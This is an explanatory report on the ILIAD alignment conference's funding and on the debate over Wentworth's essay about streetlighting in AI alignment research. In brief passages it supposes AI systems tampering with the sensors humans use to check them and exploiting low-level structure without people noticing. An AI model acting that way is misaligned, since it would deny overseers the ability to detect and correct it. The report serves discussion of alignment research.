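Iliad's programmes are expensive because it pays people to attend. The Intensives from August 2026 offered a $5,000 travel and housing allowance, and the autumn Fellowship offered $6,000 a month. If all 37 participants in August drew the full allowance, that course cost $185,000 before teaching and room costs.

In the summer of 2025, the grants database of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, listed $200,000 to Epistea for an "AI Safety Conference". The conference may have been ODYSSEY, since the timing fits well. Epistea is a Czech nonprofit that receives money on behalf of other groups, which would have suited a conference whose own organisation was only weeks or months old. But the entry does not name the conference, and the same arrangement would have suited other organisers, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed. The grant would not explain who paid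 for ILIAD in 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers $34.33 million in recommended grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn and has no entry for Iliad. It does include $276,000 for Timaeus, $258,000 for Wentworth's research and just over $1 million for PIBBSS, so Tallinn was willing to fund people and groups around ILIAD. Iliad may not have applied, or a recommendation for it may be missing from the announcement, which lists most but not all of the fund's recommendations.

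By June 2026 Iliad was advertising for someone to write grant applications and keep its "funding pipeline healthy". It gives away its tickets, houses its students and pays its reviewers, so it has little income other than grants.

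## What attendees wrote about the conference and the dispute that followed

Attendees seem to have published very little about ILIAD. In the last four months of 2024, nobody appears to have posted a day-by-day account, a review of the sessions or a complaint about the format. The best-known first-hand remarks are a few sentences in an essay about the state of the whole field, written by someone who had been scheduled to lead one of the tracks.

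Two of the groups closest to the event, Timaeus and PIBBSS, published reviews that do not mention it. Gietelink Oldenziel helped write the Timaeus review, which covered 2024 and came out in February 2025. The PIBBSS review covered its 2024 summer fellowship. Neither omission means much, because Timaeus was mainly reporting on its research and the PIBBSS fellows were on a residency in London from June to September. Simplex, the research group that Riechers and Shai founded, does not seem to have published a review of 2024.

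The liveliest personal comments come from a rejected applicant called Lorxus. Under the ILIAD announcement, Lorxus promised to make citrus sodas if accepted, perhaps with a pair of panels on the method, and linked to a prediction market on whether Lorxus would attend. After the rejection, Lorxus wrote that the organisers could not have all the nice things, but that some recommended books and "artifacts" were lying around for them to use. The exchange gives some sense of the community but doesn't describe the sessions. The lack of complaints doesn't show that participants were satisfied, since few people write up a conference whether they liked it or not.

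### Wentworth's diagnosis of the field

Wentworth posted *The Field of AI Alignment* on 26 December 2024, almost four months after the conference. He begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to describe researchers working on problems because they are easy rather than because they matter. He thinks most people in AI safety do this, and that his hope of the field growing out of it is "basically dead".

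He does not argue for that claim because, he writes, answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He instead refers readers to earlier essays and apologises to the people he is insulting. He focuses on why so many researchers would end up under the streetlight.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob chooses safety by debate between AI systems. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she has no way to make progress on it, and leaves to work on governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. Nobody in the story is lazy or dishonest. Funders can easily see that Bob is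 making progress on something, but they can hardly measure what he contributes to humanity's survival. The mechanism is much the same as in Wentworth's story of the Soviet nail factory, with research results in place of nails.

Wentworth describes a similar selection inside companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build very powerful AI also needs a safety strategy, and consults two experts. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other's views can be stretched to justify racing, so the executive adopts those. Wentworth calls the three Sam, Eliezer and Paul "for no particular reason", an obvious joke about Sam Altman of OpenAI and the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

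Wentworth admits that this kind of selection would occur even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The story of Alice and Bob therefore explains why a field might drift toward easy work, but it cannot show that the drift is a mistake, and for that he relies on the claim he declined to defend.

Wentworth's second explanation is about individuals. Carol is also working on eliciting latent knowledge, and she notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst case, people could not detect the problem, learn from their mistakes or train the system to behave better. She wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, but she doesn't see where to start within the first few seconds, so she turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this flinching away and says she justifies it afterwards. She may add an assumption that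 simplifies the problem, say that the easier version is useful progress, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. He thinks that most often she doesn't consider the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Flinching surely happens. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one go, and apparently kept inventing an assumption and then declaring the level impossible without it. The organiser can show that such an assumption was wrong because the puzzle has a known solution, but nobody can do that for Carol. A sensible researcher would also give her reasons for starting with a special case, as mathematicians often do. Wentworth says that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation, and on that view hardly anything Carol could say would count in her favour.

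He proposes recruiting different people. He blames the field's dependence on university clubs devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks these clubs supply fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who lack the skill to find a way into the hard problems. In his view, that takes roughly the ability of a "physics postdoc", though not the formal qualification, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He also thinks a physics doctorate gives more general technical skill than one in almost any other technical field, including machine learning. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

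### How much the ILIAD crowd can prove

Wentworth uses ILIAD's attendees as his example of people who can make headway. He writes that most of them did not seem likely to flinch from the hard problems "because they saw routes to tackle the problems", and that many were already making progress. He adds that theorists are not the only ones who can do this. He also proposes that physicists who move into alignment form a community mostly separate from the existing field, to encourage one another to work on the hard problems. He thinks ILIAD was a very limited first sign of such a community, and that more venues like it would speed things up.

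Wentworth's account is useful as an impression of the atmosphere. He knows the subject, and he remembers a group of people who were confident about difficult problems and wanted to discuss them with each other. He does not describe any sessions or name anyone he met.

It is much weaker as evidence about whom to recruit. Suppose that only one in ten physicists who study the hard problems sees a way into them, and that the same is true of everyone else. The other nine will mostly leave, and a conference on alignment theory will attract the one who remains. Most attendees will then see a way in, even though physics gave them no advantage. Wentworth's own account says that Alice leaves, and a physicist who had tried the hard problems and given up would be in the same position. To learn whether physics helps, he would have to count the physicists who left as well as those who came to Berkeley.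 The organisers also chose among the applicants, which filtered the group further.

People who think they see a route can also be mistaken. Bob feels that he is making progress too, and Wentworth thinks he is wrong. Wentworth judged that the ILIAD crowd, unlike Bob, were working on the real problems. He may be right, but the organisers had put him in charge of the track on how the theories fit together, and many of the participants approached alignment in the mathematical way he favours. He was therefore not well placed to notice if they were all working on easier problems instead of the real ones.

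The role of physics is doubtful even judging by the programme. A philosopher led the agent foundations track, and Murfet, one of the main figures in singular learning theory, is a mathematician.

The PIBBSS fellowship review is a slightly better test, because it describes what experienced scientists did after they entered the field. PIBBSS pairs researchers, typically with a doctorate or more, with alignment mentors. The evidence so far favours Wentworth: the 2024 group was more senior on average than the 2023 group, more of its work was close to publishable, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked out finer terms in the formula that gives singular learning theory its complexity penalty.

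But PIBBSS also reports that the more senior group worked more with present-day AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate features. Researchers had often assumed that these features occur independently, but he found that they do not. One mentor rated a piece of the fellows' interpretability work as "a 70th percentile paper". Good scientists from outside the field do not automatically choose the problems that Wentworth considers hard, and they can be useful without doing so. The comparison is loose, because there were only a dozen fellows, PIBBSS was assessing its own programme, and it had also moved to a new office and hired a programme director that year, but it still covers more than an impression formed over one week.

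### An organiser and two speakers respond

Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, replied on the forum two days after the essay appeared. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns and was flattered by the praise, but felt "ambivalent" about seeing the conference drawn into an "alignment culture war". He found blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly.

In defense of that research, he wrote that sparse autoencoders were exciting and that work on debate and on delegating oversight was vitally important. He thought frightening demonstrations of what AI systems can do had probably influenced policy far more than long essays on conceptual alignment, though they were not deep science. He argued that even talking to the AI model Claude about its feelings might prove valuable, since alignment is ultimately about the attitudes of AI systems. He also thought that experiments in ordinary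 machine learning would be essential to any well-grounded theory of deep learning. If so, theorists who kept apart from the experimenters would lack data they needed.

He also worried that Wentworth, by antagonising people who do solid work, could make it harder to win support for theory, including agent foundations. An organiser needs speakers, funders and the goodwill of other researchers, so his conciliatory tone is partly to be expected, but it has no bearing on whether his list of valuable research is right.

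One reader objected to his calling the essay uninformed. Wentworth had said openly that he was taking the poor quality of most research as given, and he may have had an argument that he chose not to present. That is fair to Wentworth, but without the argument, readers who don't already agree with him have no reason to change their minds.

Adam Shai, an announced speaker at ILIAD, let Gietelink Oldenziel share a comment that Shai had addressed partly to himself. Shai disagreed with many aspects of the mainstream approach, but thought that anyone who disagrees with it has to show a better one. He argued that theorists usually have to turn an idea into a concrete experiment or model to convince other people, and that doing so is also how they find out whether the idea is wrong. People easily fool themselves with beautiful philosophy, he wrote, whereas mainstream researchers find structure in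 existing networks and produce examples of worrying behaviour. He warned dissenters against settling into the role of the outsider "who makes no real progress even if they talk about cool stuff".

Shai's test works well for theories that apply to current networks, as his own work in computational mechanics does, but it is harder on agent foundations. A researcher who asks how an agent should reason about a world bigger than itself may need years before there is anything to run, and until then looks the same as someone who will never produce anything. Wentworth's Alice would fail the test even though she understands her problem better than Bob understands his.

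Vanessa Kosoy, another announced speaker, liked the essay better. She supported a distinct community with its own conferences, but wanted it to engage with the rest of the field. She did not think a background in physics was necessary. Her version keeps the most useful part of Wentworth's proposal, meetings where nobody asks theorists to justify theory, and still lets them learn from experimenters the rest of the year.

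Four months after the essay, the organisers said in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that they wanted a central venue to bridge the alignment forums and academia, and that they saw value in the methods of both. This divide differs from the one between theory and experiment, but wanting to bridge it fits poorly with the idea of a mostly separate community. Even so, the number of dedicated meetings grew. Besides the later conferences in the series, Gietelink Oldenziel's list of forum posts includes announcements of agent foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026. The first was announced on 19 January 2025, so planning had probably begun before Wentworth wrote.

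### Whether a field needs most of its work to be good

Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, questioned how much the complaint matters even if it is true. He wrote that in many fields "most work will be crap (often predictably so ex ante)", partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao was not an announced speaker at ILIAD, and it is not known whether he attended.

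Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but replied that in alignment the poor work also attracts the most attention and imitators. This is a more serious criticism than saying that the average quality is low, because newcomers learn what good research looks like from the work that everyone admires. It doesn't fully answer Gao, though, because the few good researchers in Gao's argument need money and colleagues more than fame.

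Both Shai and Wentworth could find support in the history of Timaeus. From a small first grant, the group grew to eight people with around $2.5 million in funding for 2025, so theorists could find support even while experiments were more fashionable. But Timaeus had also tested its theory on real networks and was turning to near-term applications. With the UK AI Security Institute, it was trying to tell whether a model passes a test by memorising answers or by generalising, and to find the theoretical limits on how far a model can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal it. Timaeus explained that practical results would help build credibility. Shai would presumably approve, but Wentworth could reply that researchers drawn to easier problems would see their work the same way.

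Some readers held a stricter view than Wentworth's. One commenter argued that certain obstacles are "defeaters", problems that will sink any attempt to align a sufficiently powerful system if nobody solves them, and that most alignment researchers don't understand them. The commenter also thought that interpretability, neuroscience and singular learning theory all study minds at the wrong level, like trying to understand arithmetic by studying a calculator's transistors. Another participant answered that the explanation sometimes does lie at a lower level, as when genes explain why children resemble their parents, and that an AI system that understood the lower level better than people do could exploit it without their noticing. The first commenter replied that a hostile system would find something to exploit anyway, and that the aim should be to build one that does not want to.

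Singular learning theory had a whole track at ILIAD, so by this commenter's standard, many of the people Wentworth praised for facing the hard problems were working on the wrong ones. This shows that people who think most of the field is working on the wrong problems still agree little about what to work on instead.

A different reader argued that experimental alignment is valuable but already has many researchers, while theory is neglected, so one more researcher should do more good in theory. This argument is better than Wentworth's because it doesn't require anyone's work to be worthless, so it could persuade someone who admires experimental work. It still assumes that the extra theorist would have a reasonable chance of making progress.

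### The verdicts a year later

Around the end of each year, LessWrong users review the previous year's posts and vote on which have lasting value. Three of them reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment*, and they disagreed sharply.

One reviewer gave the essay −4 points, calling it "anti-helpful on net, but not all bad". This was almost certainly Thomas Kwa, since the reviewer refers back to a comment that matches one Kwa made on 29 December 2024. Kwa was not an announced speaker at ILIAD either, and whether he attended is unknown. The reviewer thought that Wentworth had made checkable mistakes, for instance about the technical background of people in the MATS mentoring programme, and that his linked essays did not explain why he thought the field had failed. The reviewer also noted that "ILIAD people are split", with Kosoy for the essay and Gietelink Oldenziel against. The reviewer read most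 of the essay as a complaint from someone who likes physics-style research that the average researcher has different tastes, but accepted that people at AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy.

The reviewer's main objection was that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for tractable problems. Suppose that solving one problem would do ten times as much good as solving another, but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to solve it. The easier problem then has ten times the expected value, so the researcher should choose it. This calculation assumes that the easier result is worth something by itself. If every aligned system needs a solution to a defeater that remains unsolved, the easier result may be worth nothing. Even then, not everyone should necessarily work on the defeater, because the other parts will be needed once somebody solves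 it, and Bob may have finished one of them. The dispute therefore depends on whether the hard problems are unavoidable and whether enough capable people are working on them. Wentworth's essay contains little evidence on either point.

A second reviewer disliked the whole genre, calling it armchair psychology about why one's opponents disagree, and found the proposal to recruit smarter people uninteresting.

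The third reviewer gave it +4. They found the accounts of streetlighting, flinching and the recruiting pipeline insightful, but withheld the top score of +9 because Wentworth assumes that good researchers must start from the big problem and work backwards. The reviewer argued that people with well-developed taste can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that it is somewhat counterproductive to define the field by one problem it must solve instead of by the scientific understanding it is trying to build. ILIAD's participant-led format suits this view of research better than it suits Wentworth's.
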